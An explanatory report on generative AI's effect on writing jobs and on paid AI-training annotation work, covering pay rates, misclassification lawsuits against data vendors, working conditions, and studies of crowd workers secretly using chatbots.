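Newspapers lost much of their advertising to online platforms well before language models could write a usable article. Television companies cut back on new series after the streaming boom, and Hollywood's screenwriters were on strike for almost five months of 2023. A fall in employment among journalists or screenwriters is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect unless researchers can separate that effect from these other causes.

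### From copywriting to fiction

The decline is clearest in copywriting and other content writing. Several datasets show it, it has lasted into 2026, and AI is the most likely main cause. The evidence covers freelance work, and no study here measures copywriters on company payrolls separately. The former journalist in Dzieza's feature moved into content marketing, where the decline is best documented, and then into annotation.

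Translation has also lost freelance work, at least between widely used European languages. Demirci and colleagues left translators out of their main analysis because tools such as Google Translate had already affected demand before ChatGPT, which probably sped up an existing decline. Demand for Spanish localisation (adapting a text to local readers) has been stable, which suggests that some translation work is harder to replace.

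The evidence does not settle whether AI has reduced employment in journalism. The freelance studies do not measure reporting separately, and the loss of advertising would have shrunk newsrooms even without AI. Journalists could still be losing particular tasks to AI, such as rewriting press releases, without this appearing in any of the figures.

AI's effect on screenwriting is just as uncertain. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall for scripts, but these were for explainer videos, which are a different business from television drama. The official US count includes screenwriters but does not list them separately. The strike and the cuts in commissioning are enough to explain a bad few years, so any additional effect of AI remains unmeasured.

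Freelance job posts for fiction show no clear decline up to September 2023. These posts are for commissioned work, often ghostwriting. Most novelists depend instead on advances and royalties, which job data do not record. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects reading for pleasure to keep supporting some authors. Novelists may be losing income in ways that only surveys would detect, but a general decline in paid fiction has not been established.

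The most encouraging news for editors comes from Collins (2026), who works for an agency that sells editorial content. In *Smart companies are hiring real, human, experienced writers. Why?*, he found 301 open positions with "editorial" in the title and described AI companies looking for experienced people to improve what they publish. One of them, Perplexity, offered a senior editor between $210,000 and $290,000. Collins had no earlier count, so his figures show that demand exists but not that it is growing. For scale, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 7,900 openings for editors a year, all to replace people who leave.

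AI may raise demand for people who can judge and improve text while reducing demand for routine correction. The freelance results fit this loosely. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall in demand for editing, but the groups that lost work in the other two studies included proofreaders and copyeditors.

### New and established writers

Experience seems to protect employees more than freelancers. Hui and colleagues found that Upwork writers with higher past earnings or better records lost at least as much work as other writers, with some evidence that they lost more. In a later summary for Brookings, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they suggest that AI helps weaker freelancers produce work close to the standard of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra. Teutloff and colleagues also found no sign that experience protected freelancers. In work that AI can replace, posts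 asking for experienced freelancers fell by about 26% relative to unaffected skills and posts open to novices fell by about 17%, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

The payroll data show the opposite pattern, with the losses falling on young workers. Both results can be true because freelance clients and employers pay for different things. A client on Upwork often wants one finished text, which a chatbot can supply however experienced the writer it replaces. An experienced employee also knows the company, its customers and its past mistakes, which a model cannot easily learn from documents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend on this kind of practical knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that the same holds for writers.

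New writers face fewer openings both as employees and as freelancers. The payroll evidence suggests less junior hiring, and *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a paper on freelancers in Kenya, cites earlier research that found fewer new freelancers entering text-related work on Upwork after ChatGPT's release. Some potential entrants may have been discouraged by the lack of jobs and others may have chosen better-paid fields, but in either case fewer beginners are getting paid practice.

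## What job adverts, contracts and lawsuits show about pay

Advertised pay for annotation in late 2026 ranges from about $12 to $400 an hour, with occasional reports of more. Lawyers and doctors are near the top, while typical writing work pays roughly $24 to $37. Annotators' real earnings are harder to work out, because adverts leave out unpaid time and vendors can cut the rate from one contract to the next.

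### Advertised rates by field

The broadest comparison is *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the commercial job board AITraining.jobs recalculates every day from data vendors' public adverts. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. It gives the median advertised rate for each vendor and kind of work, but does not show how many people a vendor hired at a given rate or how many hours they worked.

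Among adverts open to US residents, the best-paying vendor typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The gap was widest in a category that combines law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median was $300 an hour and Volga Partners' was $24. Part of that gap is probably due to the category's breadth, since it includes both surgeons and bookkeepers.

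The gaps remain large in narrower fields, though differences between countries may account for some of them. The table sets the job board's medians beside rates from individual adverts. The second set comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, from Moneywise's *The train has left the station*, and from a newsletter article on Mercor's listings by Allon, *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*

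| Field | Vendors' median hourly rates, lowest to highest | Individual adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Law | $20 to $141 | Up to $400 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 to $180 | Up to $250 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 to $180 | $150 |
| Software and IT | $30 to $110 | Up to $120 |

Writing usually pays less. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Writer Jobs* (2026) put the average for an "AI training writer" in the United States at $24.29 an hour in June, with most earning between $18.51 and $27.88. Another ZipRecruiter page (2026), for the job title "AI trainer writing trainer", gave $37.20. The two titles describe much the same job but the estimates differ by half, so neither can be very precise. The official median for salaried writers works out at about $37 an hour, usually with benefits that contractors do not get. Annotation therefore seems to pay writers somewhere between a third less per hour than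 a staff job and about the same.

A few writers are offered far more. The website AI Productivity reports a rate of $150 an hour for a poet who helps a model with emotional expression, compared with $45 for a marketer who writes video captions, but one example cannot establish the going rate for poets. Screenwriters' rates are also uncertain. Moneywise reports that Robin Palmer, a Hollywood writer, spends about 30 hours a week assessing AI's creative writing through Mercor, but it does not give her rate.

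Pay depends on more than years of study. The Mercor adverts that Allon collected offered biology PhDs $60 to $80 an hour, while knowledgeable basketball fans were offered $45 to $70 an hour to judge a model's commentary on games.

### From hourly rates to income

A high hourly rate brings in little money if the work runs out quickly. One Mercor advert offered doctors and physician assistants $200 an hour for a survey lasting 30 to 45 minutes, so the whole job paid between $100 and $150.

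Averages can mislead too. Mercor claimed on its website an average rate of $86 an hour in January 2026, according to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*. Mercor's guide for job seekers, *AI Trainer Salary* (2026), put the national average for all AI trainers at $31. Both figures could be right, because Mercor recruits many experts, but the way a company calculates an average could also account for much of the difference.

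Mercor has run a project with 455 finance experts at $150 an hour and one with 5,000 generalist annotators at $21. If these were its only projects, the average of the two rates would be $85.50. But if everyone worked the same hours, the average annotator would earn about $32 an hour, because the lower-paid project has eleven times as many people. Angelo does not report which kind of average Mercor used.

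By August 2026, Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each a day, or roughly an hour and a half of work at $86 an hour, which comes to about 11 hours a week. Mercor therefore looks like a part-time job for the average contractor, though Angelo reports that some people work 40 hours a week or more.

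Unpaid time lowers the real rate further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, an annotator whose advertised rate of $15 an hour was a few cents above the UK minimum wage. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he earned about $540 for 48 hours. That is $11.25 an hour, too little to be legal if he had been an employee.

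Short contracts make the problem of unpaid time worse if each one begins with new tests or training. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler (2026) recounts doing 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months, an average of one every 12 days. A hypothetical contract that pays $50 an hour for ten hours but also requires five unpaid hours really pays about $33 an hour. If the same contract ran for 100 paid hours, the unpaid time would reduce the rate by only about $2.

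Some vendors also lower the rate partway through a task. A former annotator writing in The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, describes a rate that fell in $5 steps to $25 an hour. The $25 rate applied only for a set number of minutes, then dropped to about $14 until the task timed out. If the two periods were equally long, someone who used all the time would average about $19.50 an hour. Paying this way penalises slow, careful reading and gives annotators a reason to use a chatbot for some of the work.

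### The Musen and Nova projects

Mercor's best-known pay cut affected Musen, a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people at its peak, on a base rate of $21 an hour. One contractor told Business Insider that managers repeatedly said the client was happy and the work would continue until the end of the year. On 11 November 2025, Mercor told the contractors that Musen was ending because of "project scope changes", according to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Shortly afterwards it offered them work on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour, 24% less than before.

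In its offer email, Mercor justified the new rate by promising "steadier task volumes" and a higher limit on weekly hours, according to Business Insider reporting that Wilkins recounts in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*. Mercor also described the change as a move towards more stable earnings. The higher limit would let someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen earn the same $630 on Nova, but only by working more than 39 hours.

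The limited evidence suggests that easier or more secure work did not make up for Mercor's lower rate. A contractor who accepted the offer described the work as functionally the same for $5 less an hour, and said that many of the others had wanted to boycott Nova but could not afford to. Musen had also ended early, which gave contractors little reason to trust a promise of stability.

The new rate was below California's 2025 minimum wage of $16.50 an hour. That minimum applies to employees, but Mercor hires annotators as independent contractors.

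### Contractor status and the lawsuits

An independent contractor is legally a separate business that sells a service. In California, employers owe their employees a minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of work expenses. They owe contractors none of these, according to Clarkson Law Firm, which has sued both Scale AI and Surge AI on behalf of annotators. In return, contractors are supposed to have real independence, such as the freedom to set their own prices and serve other clients.

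California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all three conditions of the ABC test. The company must show that it does not control the work, that the work lies outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent business of the same kind. A copywriter with other clients might satisfy the third condition, but the company would still have to prove the other two. The second looks especially hard for a data vendor to meet, since it sells annotation.

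The case against Scale AI has progressed furthest. Steve McKinney, a former annotator, sued in December 2024. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), he alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour, then used algorithms to reduce their pay. He also alleged that software took periodic screenshots of annotators' computers and that Scale docked their pay when a task took longer than estimated.

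Scale disputed the claims but agreed to settle for $12.5 million, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers. A San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement, which covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, including those hired through the staffing firm HireArt. If 10,000 people claimed equal shares, each would get $1,250 before legal fees. Scale did not admit liability, and the case leaves open whether annotators are employees.

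The US Department of Labor had been investigating Scale, HireArt and Upwork over possible breaches of federal wage law since at least August 2024, but dropped the inquiry under the Trump administration, according to Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site. A Scale spokesperson told the site that the company was proud to offer flexible work and that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive". Flexibility benefits people who fit annotation around other work, but it does not resolve the complaint about control.

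Annotators made similar claims when they sued Surge AI in a California court in May 2025. They alleged that the company deliberately misclassified them and gained a "major windfall in labor costs" (Bloomberg Law, *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit*, 2025). The suit is a proposed class action, so a judge must agree before the named workers can represent the others.

Mercor's case is at an earlier stage than Scale's. A worker sued in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026, alleging that Mercor had misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the court and workers usually have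 to bring their claims one at a time, which may not be worth the trouble for someone owed a few hundred dollars. Mercor also faces at least four suits over personal information stolen in an alleged data breach in March 2026, according to HR Dive.

The European Union has a broader remedy in its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The directive covers work done entirely online and applies to companies based outside the EU when the person doing the work is inside it.

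The directive therefore probably covers an annotator in Lisbon who works for a Californian vendor, provided that the vendor organises the work and uses automated systems to monitor it or make decisions about it. Software that takes screenshots or reduces pay would be a strong sign of such systems. National courts will have to settle less obvious cases using their own countries' definitions of control. Most of the workforce described here will not benefit. About 80% of Mercor's contractors are in the United States, so at most about a fifth could qualify.

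### Why rates fall on some projects and rise on others

The available pay offers do not establish that top rates are rising. Angelo found Mercor adverts offering up to $150 an hour in January 2026, and by October recruiters were offering lawyers $400, but these were different jobs. Total spending is better evidence of growing demand. Mercor's daily payments rose from about $2 million in January to more than $4 million in August, while the reported number of contractors stayed at 30,000. If those counts are comparable, average hours or pay rates must have risen, or both.

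Demand seems to be moving towards specialists. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS. As models get better at ordinary questions, fewer people can spot the mistakes that remain. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* compares writing rubrics to designing the bar exam. If a few hundred people with that skill improve a model used by millions, its developer can afford to pay them a great deal.

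A vendor must also offer roughly what people could earn elsewhere. A busy lawyer may turn down $50 an hour because clients pay far more. A copywriter whose clients have switched to chatbots has less reason to refuse, and in the freelance studies more applicants competed for each remaining post. The decline in paid writing can therefore push down what writers earn as annotators even if their judgement is as useful to developers as before, so their low pay is weak evidence that developers do not need good writers.

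Writers also have no licence that a vendor can check quickly, as lawyers and doctors do, and a good editor's judgement is harder to verify from an application. This probably makes it easier for vendors to treat writing as generalist work and reserve their best rates for people with well-known credits or publications.

Small pay cuts save a lot of money on large generalist projects. If 5,000 people work 30 hours a week, taking $5 off the hourly rate saves $750,000 a week. The same cut for 455 finance experts saves about $68,000, and some of them would be hard to replace. A vendor under pressure from a client therefore has the most to gain from cutting the lowest rates.

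There are also few large buyers. Mercor, Surge and Scale all recruit for the same developers, so annotators who change vendor may end up with the same client. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls the vendors "labor middlemen". Competition between vendors can raise pay for scarce experts, but when one developer cancels a project, thousands of generalists may need new work in the same week.

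Non-disclosure agreements further weaken annotators' bargaining position. Advertised rates are easy to compare, but these agreements cover much of the work. Annotators who cannot discuss a project may not know what the client pays the vendor or what others earn for the same tasks. This makes it harder to argue for a raise and may help explain why wide pay differences between vendors persist.

The economist Daron Acemoglu has proposed collective bargaining over data as one response. A developer can replace almost any individual who refuses to sell their data, so one person's refusal has little effect on the price. A group that supplied a large share of the useful data could hold out for better terms. Among annotators, this would be most practical for specialists with rare skills, although they need it least. The Musen contractors had more to gain, but 5,000 people who needed rent money would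 have had to stay united while other applicants waited to replace them.

Contractor status also makes it harder for annotators to bargain together. US labour law protects employees who organise a union, but independent contractors who agree on a common price may be breaking antitrust law. The misclassification suits concern overtime and breaks, but a ruling that annotators are employees would also make it safer for them to bargain together. It would not settle who should be paid when a developer trains a model on old articles and books, whose writers never signed a contract with a data vendor.

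## What annotators report about who is hired and how the work is done

Annotators' accounts suggest that data vendors recruit journalists and screenwriters, then give many of them work that uses only part of their skill, with short deadlines and unclear instructions. Low pay would matter less to developers if vendors made full use of these writers.

### Who takes the work

Most of the writers in these accounts became annotators because other work was scarce. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes several who joined Outlier, Scale AI's platform for annotators. Carla McCanna finished a master's degree in journalism in August 2024. That December a recruiter contacted her through Handshake, a job site her university used, and she was soon working nearly full-time. Cory Clark, a reporter and photojournalist in Philadelphia with more than ten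 years' experience, stopped looking for freelance assignments to work for Outlier. US news organisations cut nearly 5,000 jobs in 2024, 59% more than in 2023, which gave vendors more qualified people to recruit.

Film and television writers tell similar stories. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 annotators, most of whom asked him to use pseudonyms. "Chris" drafted episodes of an unscripted television show until the producers dropped him, and he later learned they were using ChatGPT instead. He then accepted an offer to write a full science-fiction screenplay for an AI company. "Mimi", who had written for several streaming shows, found Mercor through a link in a Writers Guild of America Facebook group. Fowler, the screenwriter with 20 contracts in eight months, calls annotation the new waiting tables.

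These cases show that some displaced writers become annotators, but not what share of annotators they make up. bianet describes a workforce that also includes laid-off corporate professionals, people with full-time jobs who annotate in their spare time, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, but that figure does not separate them by field.

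### Which skills the work uses

Journalists who do this work mostly say they use their fact-checking skills. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, usually works for Outlier in half-hour blocks, reading real, anonymised chats and rating the model's answers against a rubric. If a user has asked for a cover letter, she checks that it includes the right experience, is grammatical and has a suitable tone. For a question about Hamlet's soliloquy, she checks the answer against current interpretations.

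Scale AI told Nieman Lab that journalists make "great general contributors" because of their writing and comprehension skills. The word "general" is consistent with the adverts, in which English-speaking journalists tended to qualify for generalist jobs, and with the modest rates that vendors offer most writers.

The four journalists in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* had very different jobs:

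- Khaleda Khan, in Canada, worked on xAI's chatbot, Grok. She corrected unnatural phrasing and traced how the model had arrived at invented facts. Many of her colleagues were writers.
- Darius Osborne, in the United States, checks AI-generated videos and other material for Meta. He said he felt he was not using journalism skills at all.
- Bisma Farooq, in India, anonymised images and flagged incorrect language in Urdu and English for Invisible Technologies, a data vendor. She found the work exhausting and stopped.
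- Bettina Blass, in Germany, spent a year and a half teaching a start-up's editing tool to turn press releases into news articles.

Blass used her craft most fully, but she used it to write rules and prompts, which steer a model without retraining it. Of the four, only Khan clearly used editorial judgement to produce training data.

Other professionals describe worse mismatches between their skills and the work. One of Dzieza's interviewees, a former online tutor, marks to the millisecond when people start and stop speaking in audio clips. An illustrator in her fifties tagged Instagram videos on Musen, Mercor's project for Meta. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that it uses experienced professionals even when any careful person could have produced the data it sells.

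### From a prompt to a reviewed rubric

Rubric projects require more of a writer. Dzieza's interviewees describe several stages, which one person may complete or a vendor may divide among several people. In such a project, a former newspaper editor might ask a model to turn a council's 900-word press release into a 150-word news story.

1. **The prompt.** The editor writes the request and supplies the press release. Some projects accept only a "stumper", a request that the current model fails. If the model handles the press release well, the editor has to make it harder, perhaps by hiding a cut to bus services in the ninth paragraph.
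2. **The ideal answer.** The editor writes the story that the model should have produced, which vendors call a "golden output". It can serve as a demonstration.
3. **The rubric.** The editor lists what made that story good. It opens with the bus cut, attributes the savings figure to the council and leaves out the mayor's praise for the council.
4. **The reasoning.** Some projects also ask for every step that led to the answer, written as if a chatbot were thinking aloud.
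5. **The review.** Other annotators grade the rubric, and the vendor delivers a batch of finished tasks to the developer.

Katya, the former content marketer, first joined a Mercor project in which each task took several hours before review. Much of the skill in the press-release example is knowing what to hide and what to omit. A less experienced annotator might reward the story for mentioning everything in the release. The first model-written rubrics in Meta's study of academic papers had the same fault.

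Some projects spread this process across teams. Mercor has asked groups of lawyers, teachers or consultants to role-play a company and create a hundred or more documents, such as meeting notes and forecasts. A second team uses the documents to write requests that a model cannot handle. This captures more of how professionals work than a single question would. One participant described several 16-hour days of writing the documents.

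### Shrinking time limits

Nearly every annotator Dzieza interviewed said that projects demanded more and allowed less time as they went on. One retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. Katya's third project allowed the same amount of time as her first for similar work, but she also had to make the model fail.

The broadest evidence on time limits comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of that group said it was often too short for accurate work. A third said short limits made them frequently skip tasks or pass them on every week.

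These percentages may not hold for annotators in general. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The union also had a cause to promote, and its announcement, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025), called on data workers to organise. The largest groups of respondents worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and some rated search results or moderated content, so their answers are poor evidence of how often screenwriters at Mercor run out of time.

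A former Outlier annotator described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. At 250 words a minute, reading a 1,000-word essay takes four minutes, which leaves one minute for grading and feedback. That may be enough time to notice a spelling mistake, but not to work out why an argument fails. An annotator who skips such a task may do less harm to the data than one who guesses.

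Some annotators work unpaid so that they can do their tasks well. Mercor tracked Chris's time to the second with software called Insightful. He turned it off while he read the instructions and whenever he worked past the target time. This gave him time to do the task properly, but it also made the task look quicker than it was. A vendor relying on those records could conclude that its target was reasonable. Vendors say they need the software to record hours accurately and catch people who use AI.

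### Changing instructions and weak review

Instructions change partly because developers are experimenting, which better managers could explain to workers but not prevent. People across the industry described a pattern to Dzieza in which a developer finds that its model is weak in, say, chemistry and buys a batch of data from chemists. Work stops while the developer tests the effect. The developer may then ask for something slightly different that takes longer than the vendor allowed for in its price, so the vendor cuts pay or tells people to work faster.

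Annotators blame managers for much of the confusion. Experienced professionals told Dzieza that managers in their twenties gave contradictory instructions and barely understood the fields they were trying to automate. Chris said he could send a careful request for guidance and get back a picture of a corgi with the words "Use your judgment", though he could be fired for poor judgment. When Mercor moved people from Musen to its lower-paid successor, Nova, it deleted the help and support channels and disabled direct messages between annotators.

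The survey respondents had similar complaints about training. Only 15% called theirs highly effective, while 36% called it not effective. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87% regularly receive tasks they aren't adequately trained for, but that figure includes people who said it happened about once a month. About 46% said it happened several times a week or more. A fact-checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work, though no one appears to have measured this.

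According to the same report, Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater might then approve a clear explanation of a heart drug without knowing whether the dose was right. If Google treated that rating as a judgment of the whole answer, the model could learn to give fluent but incorrect answers.

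Review can also remove expertise that annotators bring to the work. A business specialist at Outlier said that a reviewer without business expertise had marked down their answer. People could formally appeal, but managers often advised them to raise their average by completing more tasks instead. An editor in the same position might learn to write what reviewers expect, even when departing from the guidelines would be better. If many editors did so, they would share a bias, though the accounts do not show how often this happens.

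### Why work moves to specialists

Some developers have cut back on generalists. In 2025 xAI reduced its team of generalist "tutors", and Google's contractors dismissed some of the people who rated its AI products. Khan's contract with xAI ended after six months, probably in the second half of 2025, judging by the dates she gave the Reuters Institute. Job cuts alone do not show that specialists took over the work, because a developer may cut jobs only to save money.

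Specialists can run out of work too. Dzieza describes an annotator with a master's degree in linguistics who had written rubrics steadily for a year. In late 2025 he found the models much harder to defeat, because they could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he chose. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. If he worked the same hours at the same rate, each rubric would have cost the vendor at least three times as much. The project ended, and when he looked for another, he found adverts only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers. He had been out of work for five months when Dzieza wrote about him.

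Developers stop paying for questions that a model can already answer, because they no longer help to train it. If all the model's answers meet every criterion in the rubric, they get the same score, which gives no basis for favouring one over another in training. Developers then need harder questions, which fewer people can write.

Writing may not follow quite the same course, because a model can satisfy every item on a rubric and still produce dull prose. Editors could run out of criteria that the model fails while they can still see faults in its writing. A project might then end even though the model still writes worse than the editors do. Some vendors have instead looked for narrower kinds of judgement, and one advertised for experts in the humour of young North American teenagers.

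Short projects also make it hard to build experience. In the union survey, half of respondents had been with their current employer for a year or less. One woman who worked on Google projects had become skilled at judging a model's accuracy, tone and grammar when her employer changed her tasks without warning. Confidentiality agreements make it harder to take such experience elsewhere, because annotators can describe their work to the next vendor only in vague terms.

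### Experts outside the United States and Europe

Most annotators live in low-wage countries, according to research by the sociologist Antonio Casilli that AFP reported. He found that they were generally between 18 and 30 and earned little for their level of education. The American screenwriters described in recent reporting are therefore not typical annotators.

Being hired does not guarantee any work. Arends and Cleary, writing for the investigative outlet Africa Uncensored, collected and analysed thousands of adverts for "AI tutors" from Mindrift, a data vendor. They concluded that vendors did not promise work and used their pools of recruits to help win contracts from large technology companies. Mindrift pays for each accurately completed task, so someone without tasks earns nothing. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that most of the workers Arends and Cleary learned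 about had waited months for a first task. A vendor could truthfully tell a client that it had thousands of experts available, even if few contributed to the data.

Other skilled people are excluded because of where they live. Techsoma, an African technology site, reports that DataAnnotation, a platform owned by Surge AI, recruits mainly in the United States and is closed to most Nigerian applicants. People in several African countries therefore buy accounts registered in the United States, Canada or the Philippines, often through WhatsApp groups. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a similar trade in European accounts, with advertisements that show an Outlier dashboard.

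This trade weakens vendors' claims about their annotators, because the person who passed the screening may not be the one doing the work. The work isn't necessarily worse, since a Nigerian graduate using an American's account might write better than the account's owner. But a developer that wanted to know what Americans prefer would be misled.

Credentials can go unused in the United States as well. A worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that their employer had sought experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees, except on one task.

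### Why many people stay

Despite these problems, survey respondents liked working from home and choosing their hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. About a third of respondents reported a disability. One contractor on Google projects had moved to online work after catching Covid three times on a university campus. Flexible jobs can therefore attract capable people who could not easily work in an office or newsroom.

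Some annotators are also paid well. Dzieza spoke to a playwright earning $10,000 a month, and Khan and Osborne both earned more from AI companies than from journalism, though Blass and Farooq usually earned less. Clark called Outlier "really well-suited for journalists" and recommended it to colleagues, although he had once needed another part-time job when its projects ran out. Even Katya enjoyed her first project at Mercor, and others who joined the company early said it treated them well and gave them human supervisors they could ask for help.

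Mercor told Dzieza that its work is project-based and can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. It said many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. Scale AI said remote, flexible work tends to suit journalists' schedules. These replies address the complaint about insecurity better than the complaints about short deadlines and poor instructions, which affect part-time annotators just as much.

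### Whether the finished data was worse

Annotators see too little of the process to know whether their difficulties harmed the final data. They often don't know who the client is, and they don't see what reviewers reject or what the developer throws away. A rushed rubric may never be used, and even a careful one may go unused if the developer changes its plans.

The most direct claim about delivered data concerns Scale AI. In *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, Casilli cites leaked documents as showing that Scale hired supposed experts in bulk without proper vetting, and a TechCrunch report that Meta found Scale's data below the promised standard. Casilli is a fierce critic who compares the business to a Ponzi scheme, and he relies on other people's reporting. He also uses Arends and Cleary's investigation of idle AI tutors as evidence against Scale, but the adverts they analysed came from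 a different company, Mindrift.

Meta's reported dissatisfaction with Scale is still some evidence of a problem, because Meta had invested about $14 billion in the company and had good reason to keep using it. But the report does not establish whether the annotators' qualifications, deadlines or instructions were at fault. Meta reportedly turned to Mercor and Surge and apparently found their data good enough to buy, even though their annotators had many of the same complaints, including sudden stoppages and, at Mercor, shrinking deadlines.

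## How often annotators secretly use language models

Short deadlines give annotators a reason to use a chatbot, but how many do so depends heavily on the task and platform. In 2023, about a third of crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for researchers and companies) appear to have used a model when asked to summarise a medical abstract. Regular ChatGPT users on Prolific relied on it for only 1% of tasks, across a much wider range of work. Neither figure covers the vetted experts whom data vendors now recruit to write rubrics and compare answers.

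### Summaries on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

The first widely cited estimate came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words each. The researchers chose this task because it is laborious for a person and easy for a model. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries.

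To detect machine-written summaries, the researchers trained a classifier on human-written summaries from a study published in 2019 and 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. It classified 99% of test examples correctly, or 97% when the abstracts were not in its training data. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, had identified only six of ten known ChatGPT summaries.

The classifier gives each summary a probability of being machine-written. Counting every summary above 50% gives 21 of the 46, or 46%. Counting only those above 98% gives 15, or 33%. The often-quoted range of 33 to 46% therefore reflects only the choice of threshold. With sampling error included, the true share could be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

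Keystroke records provided an independent check on the classifier. Workers typed five of the summaries in full, and the classifier labelled all five as human. They pasted text into the other 41, but pasting alone is weak evidence of language model use, since some workers reused sentences from the abstract. However, 13 of the pasted summaries had little text in common with the abstract, and the classifier labelled ten of those as machine-written even at the stricter threshold.

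A month later the team repeated the task on Prolific with a larger sample (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*). Three ways of counting gave estimates of 33% to 35% for the share of the 161 workers who used a language model. In a second experiment with 720 workers, 28% of those who faced no restrictions used one. The workers in the first experiment had no instructions about models, so many of those who used one broke no rule, but they did pass off its text as their own.

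The machine-written summaries were better at keeping the key terms in the abstract, retaining 40% of them compared with 31% for human summaries. But they were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a measure of shared wording, compared with 27.1% for human summaries. A developer who bought such text as demonstrations might be pleased with each one but end up with many similar answers.

### What workers admit

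Asking workers whether they used a language model is cheaper than training a classifier, but many who did won't admit it. In the Prolific experiment, 31 workers revealed their use by finishing impossibly fast or by pasting text that contained traces of ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted using a model. The study's preprint, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), reports that the researchers had promised that an admission would not affect workers' pay or accounts.

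Self-reports are more useful for comparing platforms, if workers on each platform conceal their use to a similar degree. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, questioned workers on Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Clickworker at two points in time. Reported use did not change between the two, but Mechanical Turk workers reported far more use than workers on the other platforms.

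The wording of the question also matters. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a model on open-ended questions. In another survey, from July 2026, only 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and better evidence suggests the second is too low.

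### Surveys and everyday tasks

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected people of using a language model if they copied the questions and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted text as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using one. They suspected 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk.

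The samples are so small that the Prolific figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of their accounts may have belonged to a single operation.

The answers suspected of being written with a language model again lacked variety. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected model users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci. Only one of the other participants named a scientist. As a group, the other participants more often chose a friend, a relative or a performer.

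The strongest evidence comes from workers' chat histories rather than text detectors. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their histories. The researchers matched these histories to Prolific's records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026 to see what workers asked ChatGPT during a task.

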